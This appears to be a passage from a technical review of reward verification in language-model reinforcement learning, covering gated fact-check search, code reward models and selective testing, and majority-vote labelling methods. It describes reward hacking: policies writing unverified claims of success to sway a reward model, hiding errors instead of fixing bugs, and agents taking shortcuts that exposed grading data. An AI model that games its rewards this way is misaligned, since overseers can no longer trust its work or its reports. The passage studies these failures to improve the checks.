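| FELM-WK | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.60 |
| HoVER | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.71 |

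The SciFact and HoVER samples contain fewer than 200 claims each, so a difference of two or three points may be due to chance. The gain was largest for a weak model, GPT-3.5-turbo, whose F1 for false claims on FELM-WK rose from 0.23 to 0.66. The systems in these comparisons differ in search method as well as in the gate, but PCC also did better when Wang and colleagues gave both systems the same search module.

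Both scores may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues measured calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini on HoVER, the gap was 39 points for stated confidence, 21 for PCC and 17 for consistency alone. Consistency alone had the smallest gap in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and PCC had the smallest in 5. PCC's 21-point gap on HoVER is also large for a system that decides which claims to leave unchecked.

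### A misconception that never reaches the search engine

Wang and colleagues illustrate consistency with the claim "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Current models correctly identify Canberra as the capital, so suppose a cheap checker has learned that it is Sydney. The numbers here are invented, with both thresholds at 0.8.

The checker gives "True" a probability of 0.97 and "False" 0.02, for a certainty of 0.95. When told to assume the claim is true, it writes that Sydney is Australia's capital and largest city. When told to assume the claim is false, it still writes that the claim is correct because the federal parliament sits in Sydney. These explanations agree, so the contradiction score is 0.04 and consistency is 0.96. Certainty and consistency both pass, so the system accepts the claim without a search.

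A checker that knew the right answer would have produced similar scores, with both explanations naming Canberra. Consistency shows that the checker's belief is stable, but a stable belief can be false. Asking for the verdict several times and measuring agreement would fail for the same reason.

Now suppose the checker has learned the misconception less thoroughly. It still gives "True" a probability of 0.97, but when prompted to assume that the claim is false, it outputs Canberra as the capital. The contradiction score rises to 0.90 and consistency falls to 0.10, which triggers a search on whether the capital is Sydney or Canberra. The second score can therefore expose a wrong answer if the checker has learned the correct fact, but it can't supply a fact that the checker never learned.

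In training, the first checker would accept Sydney as the capital of Australia and reject "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with equal confidence. If half of the policy's answers say Sydney and half say Canberra, the average reward is 0.5. Relative to that average, Sydney scores +0.5 and Canberra −0.5, so the update makes Sydney more likely and Canberra less likely. The policy would learn the misconception from its reward, even if it could answer correctly before training.

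Models sometimes fail to search for facts that have changed. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed after their training data ended, using wording such as "currently". The models could search but were not told to. GPT-5-mini answered 36 of the questions without searching and got them all wrong, which accounted for about 40% of its errors. The other three models skipped the search on 6% to 9% of the questions, and those answers were all wrong too.

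### Confidence once search is available

In a revision with experiments from August 2026, Kale also asked the same models 783 questions about older facts, with and without a search tool. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 1. The calibration gap below is again the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, search off → on | Calibration gap in points, off → on | Wrong answers when it chose not to search |
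|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% → 85% | 10 → 27 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% → 75% | 14 → 26 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 76% → 91% | 10 → 17 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% → 87% | 8 → 21 | 11% |

Search made every model more accurate but made its stated confidence less informative. The figures don't fully support Kale's interpretation that the models were overconfident. If a model is right 85% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 15 points, even if it always claims to be certain. GPT-5-mini's gap was 27 points, and the other three models' gaps also exceeded the limits set by their accuracy. Either the models were also underconfident in many correct answers, or the two measurements cover different sets of answers.

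In either case, a threshold chosen with search off may not work with search on. A developer could ask for the model's confidence before giving it access to the tool, since the gap was only 8 to 14 points without the tool. Kale recommends combining stated confidence with other signals, such as agreement among sources. Kale also says that confidence-gated search offers a good trade-off between accuracy and cost, but the paper has no table of results for such a gate.

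### Errors that remain after a search

A search improves the reward only if the checker reads the results correctly. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model and traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search index to the final verdict. In one condition, they made the evidence easy to find by searching small collections built from the passages that human annotators had relied on. A single search delivered the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

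The system was still wrong about 78 of the 293 claims, and in 56 of these cases the model that gave the verdict had the complete evidence. Some errors came from safeguard rules that changed a verdict to "not enough information" when the model had not properly supported it. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model found the passage that refutes it and reasoned correctly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch but withdrew the verdict instead of correcting it. Another rule, meant for claims that report what someone said, withdrew ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It also treated "states" as a verb of speech in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states".

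More searching did not clearly help. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a gate that searched once, had the model judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and searched again if it wasn't. Using the full Wikipedia collection of 20.8 million passages, the gate scored 65% on the FEVER dataset and 56% on its adversarial successor, compared with 62% and 57% for a single search. On real-world claims from archived web pages, it scored 34%, compared with 36% for a single search. The gate used more than twice as many model calls as the single search. Repeated runs of the single search differed by just as much, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The gate always ran the first search, so this result is little evidence about skipping that search, as FIRE can.

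The larger collection also made the system worse at recognizing when it lacked evidence. For 65 of the Wikipedia claims, the correct verdict was "not enough information". The system got 49 of them right with the small collections but only 14 with the full one, because it found pages on the right subject and treated them as decisive. A reward based on these verdicts would sometimes be wrong even for claims sent to the tool. "Not enough information" also needs its own reward. Counting it as a failure penalizes the policy for true statements that the search couldn't confirm, while counting it as a pass gives full reward to false statements too obscure for the search to refute.

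### Factuality rewards that training can afford

None of these four studies trains a policy. Two others do, and both avoid live searches by doing the expensive work before training starts.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) search Google before training, using an existing answer to each prompt, and save up to ten web pages per prompt. During training, the system selects the eight most relevant passages, and a verifier model reads them alongside the policy's whole response. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because the verifier reads the response in one pass, training is two to four times faster than with VeriScore, a reward that checks each claim separately.

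On Qwen3-8B, this reward cut the rate of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%. Wrong answers to short questions fell by 44.4% on one benchmark and 21.7% on another, largely because the policy said "I don't know" more often. During training, a false statement earns full reward if the passages don't mention it. The policy had not merely shifted to claims missing from the saved pages, however, because the stricter evaluation counted a claim as correct only if documents supported it.

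Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use no documents during training. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist for each question. Supported and refuted claims together train a *truthfulness model*, which scores each new claim from its text alone. The policy earns reward for covering the checklist accurately and for making claims that the truthfulness model rates highly.

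The truthfulness model is a reward model that takes little compute and never escalates to tool verification. Its advantage over FIRE's first step is that its developers have corrected it against evidence. If the original model often says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the truthfulness model can learn to score that claim low because Wikipedia contradicts it. The three approaches would therefore treat this misconception differently.

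| Approach | When it searches | Likely fate of the Sydney claim | False claims most likely to earn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved documents | Before training | Pages about Australia contradict it | Claims that the saved pages don't mention |
| Truthfulness model | Before training | Scores low if the original model made the same mistake | Claims unlike those the original model made |
| Confidence gate | During training, for doubtful claims | Passes without a search | Claims that the checker wrongly believes |

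Of the three methods, only the gate can look up a claim that nobody anticipated, but it does so only when the checker's confidence is low. The other two handle common misconceptions well but may become less reliable as the policy's answers start to differ from those its developers prepared for.

Checking every claim against evidence doesn't prevent exploitation either. If the reward is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, a detailed answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9, while one with only two safe claims scores 1. Li and colleagues found that rewards of this type consistently raised precision but reduced coverage, so they added the checklist. Chen and colleagues found that training on VeriScore lowered the policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for their own reward. This is a specification error,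 because the policy would learn to say less even if the checker were right about every claim.

An all-or-nothing reward also favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being free of errors, and one with five claims has a 77% chance. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that their policy made nearly as many correct claims as before. They penalised it for moving away from the original model and stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the result may depend on those restraints.

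None of the six studies trains a policy on a reward from confidence-gated search. Self-RAG, which Pavlíček and colleagues mention, trains a model to request documents while it writes, but these documents inform the model and don't determine which of its claims a grader checks. We therefore don't know how quickly a policy would find the claims that a gate like FIRE's accepts from memory.

Saved documents also make such a gate less useful. Once the pages are on disk, checking another answer to the same prompt takes one verifier pass and no search. A gate saves the most when the prompts are new or the facts change quickly, but models skipped searches they needed on Kale's questions about recent changes.

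## Running tests on some code and scoring the rest

Code is easier to check than most factual claims, because running a program against tests shows directly what it does. A learned model can also estimate from the text alone whether the program works. The main systems that use both checks don't use the learned model's uncertainty to decide what to test, even though code seems ideal for that kind of escalation. Some test the candidates that the learned model rates highest, and others test every output or none.

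### Reading a patch and running it

Most of this work concerns *coding agents*, language models that explore a code repository, edit files and run commands, then submit a set of code changes called a *patch*. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that a correct patch should pass.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a checker of each kind. Their reward model is a 14-billion-parameter language model that runs no code. It reads the issue, the patch and the full record of the agent's thoughts, commands and outputs, then predicts YES or NO. The score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)). For the other checker, a second agent writes scripts of ten tests that try to reproduce the bug. A patch scores one point for each test it passes, but zero if it does worse than the best candidate on the project's *regression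 tests*, which check that existing features still work.

The generated tests often failed to separate good patches from bad ones. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best wrong one. Many did not trigger the bug, and others had bugs of their own and failed even the reference solution. A few were *toxic*, meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. On a small number of problems, up to 10% of the tests were toxic.

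The reward model rarely gives two patches the same score, but its input includes the agent's own account of its work. When it wrongly approved a patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, its attention was highest on passages where the agent claimed to have reproduced the issue and handled edge cases. A policy could learn to write such claims whether or not they are true.

But attention is weak evidence of what drives a score, and a more direct test suggests a smaller effect. The reward model solved 42.8% of the benchmark when it chose among 26 patches per problem. A version trained without the agent's thoughts solved 41.4%, and one that saw only the final patch solved 37.6%. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the commands and their outputs, which can contain real evidence, such as the results of tests the agent ran itself.

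### Choosing among 26 patches

Jain and colleagues combined the two checks to choose one patch per problem. They did not use the result as a training reward. Candidate k gets the score

h(k) = s(k) + t(k) if s(k) is among the n highest reward model scores, and h(k) = −∞ otherwise.

Here s(k) is the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, and t(k) is the test score. The reward model first selects n candidates, and the tests then rank them. Since t is a whole number, s affects the ranking only when two candidates pass the same number of tests. The paper does not give the value of n.

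| How the patch is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Reward model alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Both, with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Both, without the top-n cut | 49.8% |
| Both, with the top-n cut | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

Breaking ties accounts for 6.1 of the 7.3 points gained over tests alone. The top-n cut adds the other 1.2 points, or six problems, which could be chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that the cut helps by keeping toxic tests away from poor patches. Ignoring test results for the low-scored candidates did no visible harm, which is useful to know for escalation.

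Luo, Jain and colleagues report a similar pattern for a follow-up agent in *DeepSWE*. The agent solved 42.2% of problems in one attempt and 59.0% when a verifier chose among several attempts. At least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 71.0% of problems.

### Testing the favourites instead of the doubtful cases

The top-n cut tests the patches that the reward model scores highest, including those it scores with high confidence, because one of them will be chosen. An uncertainty rule skips these patches and tests the ones with middling scores.

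In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent writes five patches for one bug, and there is time to test only two. The reward model is confident in its score for patch A, but the score is wrong.

| Patch | Correct? | Reward model score | Tests it would pass, of 10 | Tested for high score | Tested for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.96 | 9 | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | 0.85 | 10 | Yes | No |
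| C | No | 0.60 | 7 | No | Yes |
| D | No | 0.45 | 7 | No | Yes |
| E | No | 0.10 | 4 | No | No |

The high-score rule tests A and B. Their totals are 9.96 and 10.85, so it chooses B, the correct patch. The uncertainty rule also tests two patches, C and D, because their scores are closest to 0.5. Both fail, so it submits A, which has the highest remaining score. A is incorrect, but the rule didn't test it because the reward model was confident in it.

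Testing the right patches helps only if the tests distinguish between them. B wins here only because of one test that A fails and B passes. Without it, both patches would pass all nine remaining tests, and the reward model would break the tie in favour of A. A would also win, by 9.96 to 9.85, if one of the other nine tests were toxic and B failed it.

In training, every patch needs a reward, not only the best one. Suppose a tested patch earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, while an untested patch earns its reward model score. Under the uncertainty rule, the average reward is 0.38. A, the confident error, is 0.58 above that average and B, the correct patch, is only 0.47 above it, so the update would favour A. Under the high-score rule, the average is 0.43, with A 0.43 below it and B 0.57 above, so the update would favour B.

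However, the high-score rule leaves C with an unearned reward of 0.60, slightly above average. If training raises the scores of such patches, they eventually reach the top two and get tested, but a policy could also learn to write faulty patches that score just below the top two. Giving untested patches a reward of 0 would prevent this, but it would also punish every correct patch that the reward model scores too low to be tested.

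The rule also works less well if confident errors become common. If all five patches were confident errors, testing the top two would catch 40% of them. Assuming that honest attempts still earned an average of 0.60, that would be barely enough in the invented example at the start of the report, where confident errors no longer earned more than honest attempts once the tool caught 37% of them.

### Code reward models in training

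Two recent code reward models have been used as training rewards, but neither includes a rule for choosing which outputs to send to the sandbox, the isolated environment where tests run. The closest case is still *Verify Less, Evolve More*, which ran machine-learning proposals only when its critic's votes were split.

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without running any tests on its programs. They first trained a different policy on 24,000 programming problems with reliable tests, then used the programs it wrote to train a reward model to prefer programs that passed every test. The new policy learned from the reward model's score, except that programs that did not parse as valid code got a reward of 0.

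Averaged over four benchmarks, the new policy solved 38.6% of problems, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on test results. With a larger base model, the figures were 43.4% and 39.1%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to the more detailed reward, which can give different scores to two programs that both fail. The benchmarks run the code, so programs that only look right cannot have inflated these results.

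The result depends heavily on the reward model. Policies trained with two existing ones, SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM, solved only 29.3% and 33.2% of problems. On a larger set of problems, the SkyworkRM run collapsed, and the policy trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse. Even CodeScaler gave its highest score to a wrong program in about 20% of answer groups, although some of those groups may have contained no correct program. Testing only the top program in each group would have exposed these errors. The error rate may be higher on new outputs, because the 20% figure comes from the same policy and problems that supplied the reward model's training data.

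Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, kept the tests and added a learned score to every result. With s between 0 and 1, their reward for a coding agent is

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests,
- s if it fails,
- −0.5 + s if the agent does not finish.

A failed patch can therefore never receive a higher reward than a successful one, however convincing it looks. The policy trained on this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while the policy trained on tests alone solved 51.8%. The gap of 15 problems could be chance, but the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks. Training on the learned score alone gave faster progress at first but weaker results later.

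Confident errors can still affect training even when every attempt is tested. If all attempts at a problem fail, they differ only in s, so the update favours the failed attempt with the highest s. Such ties are common in agent training. In one run reported in *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), all eight attempts had the same outcome, either pass or fail, in 44.7% of groups in the first epoch and 51.4% in the last.

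Shum and colleagues also show that a reward model can be good at choosing patches but bad at training a policy. Two early versions improved the choice among several patches by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When each was used as the reward for training, one run improved smoothly and the other collapsed. The reward model used in the collapsed run often gave high scores to failed patches. It was about three times worse calibrated than the other and worse at ranking right patches above wrong ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of calibration.

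Their theoretical argument relies too heavily on calibration. They conclude that a calibrated reward model produces the same average update as the true labels, but this follows only if, among patches with the same score, the correct ones do not differ systematically from the wrong ones in ways the policy can learn. If the wrong ones share a pattern, such as hiding the error message instead of fixing the bug, training can still push the policy toward them, as in the invented example at the start of the report.

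### How much time selective testing would save

For coding agents, a gate on test runs would save very little training time. Du and colleagues timed 3,699 training trials, which lasted 920 seconds on average. The agent's own work took 841 seconds, or 91.3% of the total, and verification took 36 seconds, or 3.9%. A gate that skipped 70% of verifications would save about 25 seconds per trial, less than 3%, if the skipped ones were of average length. The sandbox would still be needed because the agent runs commands in it while working.

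A few very slow verifications raise the average. Half finished within 4.1 seconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 928 seconds each and account for at least a quarter of all verification time. An uncertainty gate would not target these cases, because a patch that the reward model is unsure about is not necessarily slow to test. Du and colleagues instead set separate time limits for each stage and let new trials start without waiting for slow ones. They also exclude trials that time out from the update, so the policy isn't penalised for a stalled machine.

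Running the reward model also takes computing resources. Agents' records are long, and Shum and colleagues found that a model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of them. They extended the limit to 256,000 tokens, which roughly doubled the memory needed.

Selective testing helps more with short programs, which take less time to write. On 467 competition problems with eight candidates each, the reward model CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem. A method that wrote eight tests and ran them took 3.20 seconds, about two thirds of which went to writing the tests. Running them took about 1.1 seconds, so if tests already exist, the reward model is about 3.5 times faster instead of ten times.

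The larger saving comes from not having to create tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 generated problems that had no tests, and the smaller policy's average rose from 38.6% to 39.6%. Before a gate could have escalated these programs, someone would have had to write or generate tests for them, and generated tests can be unreliable, as the errors in R2E-Gym's tests show.

### When the tests are wrong

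Human-written tests can also be wrong. Some tasks in the original SWE-bench had vague descriptions, tests that accepted only one particular implementation, or tests that failed on the wrong operating system or Python version. To remove such problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that many faults had survived. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had struggled with. But even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. The success rates above for R2E-Gym, DeepSWE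 and SWE-RM all depend on these tests. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark.

If the reward model is unsure about a correct patch, escalating to a test that wrongly rejects it replaces a moderate reward with 0. The reward model may also have learned the same mistake, because developers label its training data by running tests. Shum and colleagues dropped problems that no attempt had solved, partly to remove unfair tests, but this does not catch a test that accepts only one of several valid solutions. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of label quality by training a second version of CodeScaler on problems with automatically generated tests. The policy trained with this version solved 11.6% of problems on the CodeForces benchmark,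 compared with 16.0% for the policy trained with the standard version.

Policies can exploit the sandbox as well. Du and colleagues saw agents take shortcuts that exposed grading information, so they hid the repository's history during each trial and restricted network access. They also found that the verification code applied the reference patch incorrectly in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected.

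The machine that runs the code can also distort the result, especially when speed matters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for being both correct and fast, ranking each program's speed against human solutions. When they reran unchanged code on machines that were also training the policy, its rank moved by an average of 41 percentile points because the tests competed with other work for the processors. The original tests took only 0.09 seconds on average, so a small delay could change the ranking.

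Chambon and colleagues moved the test runs to a separate cluster, wrote longer tests and corrected for gradual changes in the cluster's speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. They measured speed, but a pass/fail test with a time limit has the same weakness, because on a busy machine it can fail a correct patch that runs close to the limit.

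## Trusting the majority answer and buying labels for the rest

The systems described so far use a separate model to score the policy's answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, instead samples several answers to each prompt from the policy and uses the most common final answer as the label. Samples that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This needs no reference answers, so a model can train on the same questions it has to answer in use.

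Rewarding the majority answer often works well. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 32.7% to 73.0%. When the most common answer is right, rewarding it makes each sample more likely to be right. But agreement among samples is also a common measure of confidence, and this training directly increases it.

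### How a wrong majority grows

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but five of eight samples say 12 and three say 15, so the majority vote makes 12 the label. Under GRPO, each sample that says 12 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each that says 15 gets −1.29, so the update pushes hardest against the correct samples.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far one round of these rewards can move the majority answer's share p:

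p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the samples. A single gradient step covers only part of this distance. The table uses β = 1 and assumes that each round rewards the answer 12 without checking it.

| Rounds | Share of samples saying 12 | Accuracy | Chance that at least six of eight say 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 38% | 37% |
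| 1 | 82% | 18% | 84% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 98% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | over 99% |

The last column shows how a gate would perform if it accepted any vote of six or more and sent closer votes to a tool. At the start, it would probably catch this mistake. After two unchecked rounds, it would almost never catch it, even with the same threshold.

He and colleagues prove that the policy converges on whichever answer won the first vote, right or wrong. The proof assumes that the winner never changes and that every update raises its share.

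Taking more samples doesn't help with this kind of error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for a wrong label. In the first, the policy's most likely answer is right but loses the vote in an unlucky sample, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. In the second, the policy's most likely answer is wrong, and more samples make that answer more likely to win. In the example, 12 would win about 78% of the time with nine samples and about 98% of the time with 65. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the second kind of error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only under strict consensus, which removes weakly supported labels but would still accept a wrong answer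 that wins by seven votes to one.

### What happens in longer runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority answers as labels and once with true answers. Training on majority answers worked as well or better at first. Later, the reward for matching the majority kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. Tuning changed when this happened, but even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

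They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for low-entropy answers. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's preference for the answer it already favored. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

However, errors on one problem don't always damage others. He et al. trained a model on six problems where the sample with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and the model learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. They also found that training on small datasets avoids the collapse, so they consider majority rewards reasonably safe for adapting a model to a small set of test questions. Long training runs on large datasets are riskier, and those datasets also cost the most to label.

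### Choosing which labels to buy

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, ask how to spend a limited number of true labels in such a run. In each of T rounds, the policy writes eight samples for each of n prompts. The learner then picks a set of prompts Iₜ and receives their reference answers. The aim is to make the run's best checkpoint as good as possible, subject to

(1 / nT) · Σₜ |Iₜ| ≤ p

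where p is the budget, set at 20% in the main experiments. The learner buys reference answers, not tool calls. One label settles all eight samples for a prompt, whereas a code run usually checks one sample at a time. The experiments also treat every purchased label as correct, which a tool's verdict may not be.

To decide which labels are worth buying, Wang, Lu and colleagues compare the advantages A that the true label would produce with the advantages Ã from the majority label. The *corrective advantage gap* is the distance between them:

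s = ‖A − Ã‖

In the paper's worked example, two of eight samples give the answer 3, two give 4, one gives 10, one gives 6, and two give no usable answer. The majority vote selects 3, but the correct answer is 6. With the majority label, the two samples that answered 3 each get an advantage of 1.73, and the correct sample gets −0.58. With the true label, the correct sample gets 2.65 and all the others get −0.38. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 4.41.

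The gap ranks prompts very differently from uncertainty. The table applies their formula to some simpler votes, with entropy measuring how divided each vote is.

| Vote | Entropy | Corrective advantage gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 3 wrong | 0.66 | 0 |
| 5 wrong, 3 right | 0.66 | 5.66 |
| 7 wrong, 1 right | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| 7 wrong, 1 wrong in another way | 0.38 | 2.83 |
| 8 wrong, all with the same answer | 0 | 0 |

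An entropy rule would select the first two prompts for labeling, although the first doesn't need a label. It would skip the third, where the majority label does just as much harm as in the second. Ranking prompts by the gap gives a confident error high priority if at least one sample has the right answer.

When all eight responses give the same wrong answer, the error scores 0 because knowing the true answer would not change the update. The responses would still receive identical rewards, from which GRPO gets no learning signal. A label can help the policy learn the right answer only while the policy still sometimes produces it.

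### Predicting the gap without the label

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang, Lu and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate what they need before buying labels. They call the whole method CARE. The classifiers use the policy's internal activations, its response lengths and the pattern of votes.

The first classifier estimates the probability that the majority label is right. The most reliable 25% of prompts (10% for the smallest model) keep their majority labels, and the method scales down their advantages by the estimated reliability. For the other prompts, the second classifier predicts how many of the outvoted samples are correct, which is enough to calculate an expected gap. The prompts with the largest expected gaps receive true labels, up to the budget.

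CARE discards prompts that get neither a majority label nor a purchased one. If it buys labels for 20% of prompts and uses majority labels for 25%, about 55% of prompts have no effect on the policy in that round.

The main comparison used three Qwen3 base models and two passes through 17,398 maths problems, so the budget came to about 3,500 labels per pass. Each figure is an average over six maths benchmarks.

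| Training signal | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, most divided votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, least probable responses | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20%, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

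Buying labels for the most uncertain prompts helped very little, as both uncertainty rules scored within a point of using no true labels. Results on logic puzzles were more erratic. With the 4B model, majority labels alone scored 26.3%, buying labels at random scored 29.6%, and the two uncertainty rules scored about 12.8% each, while CARE reached 85.3%. With the 8B model, both uncertainty rules beat random choice but remained more than 60 points below CARE.

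The comparison favours CARE in one respect, because all the other selection rules, including the one that used the true gap, kept majority labels on the remaining 80% of prompts, while CARE discarded most of them. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the four rival methods on their purchased labels alone, all of them improved, so some of CARE's lead comes from ignoring doubtful majority labels. After tuning, the 1.7B version used no majority labels for the logic puzzles. The choice of labels also matters, because replacing the second classifier with a random choice lowered CARE's scores.

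CARE also led at other budgets on the 1.7B model. It matched full supervision with 40% of the labels and slightly exceeded it with 80%.

### Prompts that are confident and wrong

*When Self-Belief Misleads* gives no error rate for confident prompts, but one of its preliminary experiments provides related evidence. The selection rules in that experiment selected prompts for labeling only from those whose majority answer was wrong, information that no real system would have. Correcting the votes with the largest gaps mostly prevented collapse, while correcting the most divided votes did not.

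This is decent evidence that the errors an uncertainty rule doesn't correct can make training collapse. It doesn't show that confident errors in particular were the cause, since random correction also failed. In another test, giving all the wrong majority labels zero weight kept training stable, so the collapse came from wrong labels.

CARE has a similar blind spot. After a warm-up period, prompts that the first classifier rates as reliable don't receive true labels in that round. The classifiers learn only from true labels, so if the first one confidently rates a wrong majority answer as reliable, no label corrects the mistake. Labels from the warm-up give some protection, because every prompt is eligible for one then. But the training buffer holds 2,048 examples and drops the oldest first. At about 13 new labels per step, the warm-up labels could be gone after about 160 steps of a run of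 more than 500. Getting true labels for a small random sample of the prompts rated reliable would keep testing the classifier.

CARE has an advantage over a plain vote because its classifiers also use the policy's activations and response lengths. They can flag even a seven-to-one vote as possibly wrong if it resembles earlier mistakes.

### T3RL: giving verified answers more votes

Liao and colleagues use a tool instead of reference answers. Their method, T3RL, keeps the majority vote but gives more weight to samples that pass a code check.

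1. The policy writes up to 64 samples for a maths problem.
2. For each sample, a second language model writes a Python program that recomputes the answer from the problem. It can use the sample's reasoning as a hint.
3. An interpreter runs the program. The sample passes if the program's output matches its answer.
4. A sample that passes counts for ω votes, and one that fails counts for one. The main setting is ω = 5.
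5. The answer with the most votes becomes the label. As before, matching samples earn 1 and the rest earn 0.

In the earlier example, if only the three correct samples passed, the correct answer, 15, would win by 15 votes to 5. A single correct sample would still lose to seven wrong ones, by 5 votes to 7. A weight of 10 would reverse that result, but it would also give more influence to wrong samples that pass.

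T3RL checks every sample, so it has no escalation rule. This includes samples where the majority is confident but wrong, which an uncertainty threshold would miss.

T3RL beat majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though often by less than the variation between runs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Training signal | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
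| No training | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| Majority labels | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| T3RL | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 |

The gain on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, equals one and a half problems. About half of it came from the second model's judgement, since the same model without an interpreter reached 18.3. Giving the interpreter to the policy, with no separate verifier, produced worse results than plain voting.

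The verifier judged only about 73% of samples correctly, and for at least two of the three policies tested, just 38% to 39% of the samples it passed were right. These figures imply that about a fifth of all samples were right, so a pass roughly doubled the chance that a sample was correct. That makes the verifier useful in a vote but too weak to replace one, and performance fell when Liao and colleagues counted only the verified samples.

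Training with a weaker verifier gave worse results than majority voting alone. With a verifier of half a billion parameters, the average over three benchmarks was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for voting. The small verifier often wrote a program that just printed the sample's own answer, so the outputs matched and the sample passed. Running a program adds outside evidence only if the program calculates the answer independently.

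The tool was far more useful when the problem was easy to translate. On logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth, the verifier wrote the constraints for Z3, a program that solves logical formulas. With Z3, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while majority voting lowered it to 48.6%.

### What a gate on T3RL would save

Running the verification code takes about 49 milliseconds per program and less than 1% of training time, but writing it takes more computation. With 64 samples per problem, T3RL used 586,000 tokens and majority voting used 365,000, so verification accounts for about 38% of T3RL's total. A gate that skipped 70% of the checks would save roughly a quarter of the tokens. That is a much larger saving than for the coding agents, whose tests took up little of the training time.

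But Liao and colleagues found that taking fewer samples and verifying them all worked better on AIME 2024 than holding a larger vote. With 16 verified samples per problem, T3RL scored 20.0 using 147,000 tokens, while majority voting with 64 samples scored 15.8 and used two and a half times as many. A gate based on the vote would skip verification when the vote was most lopsided, even if a wrong answer had won.

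### Filtering majority labels

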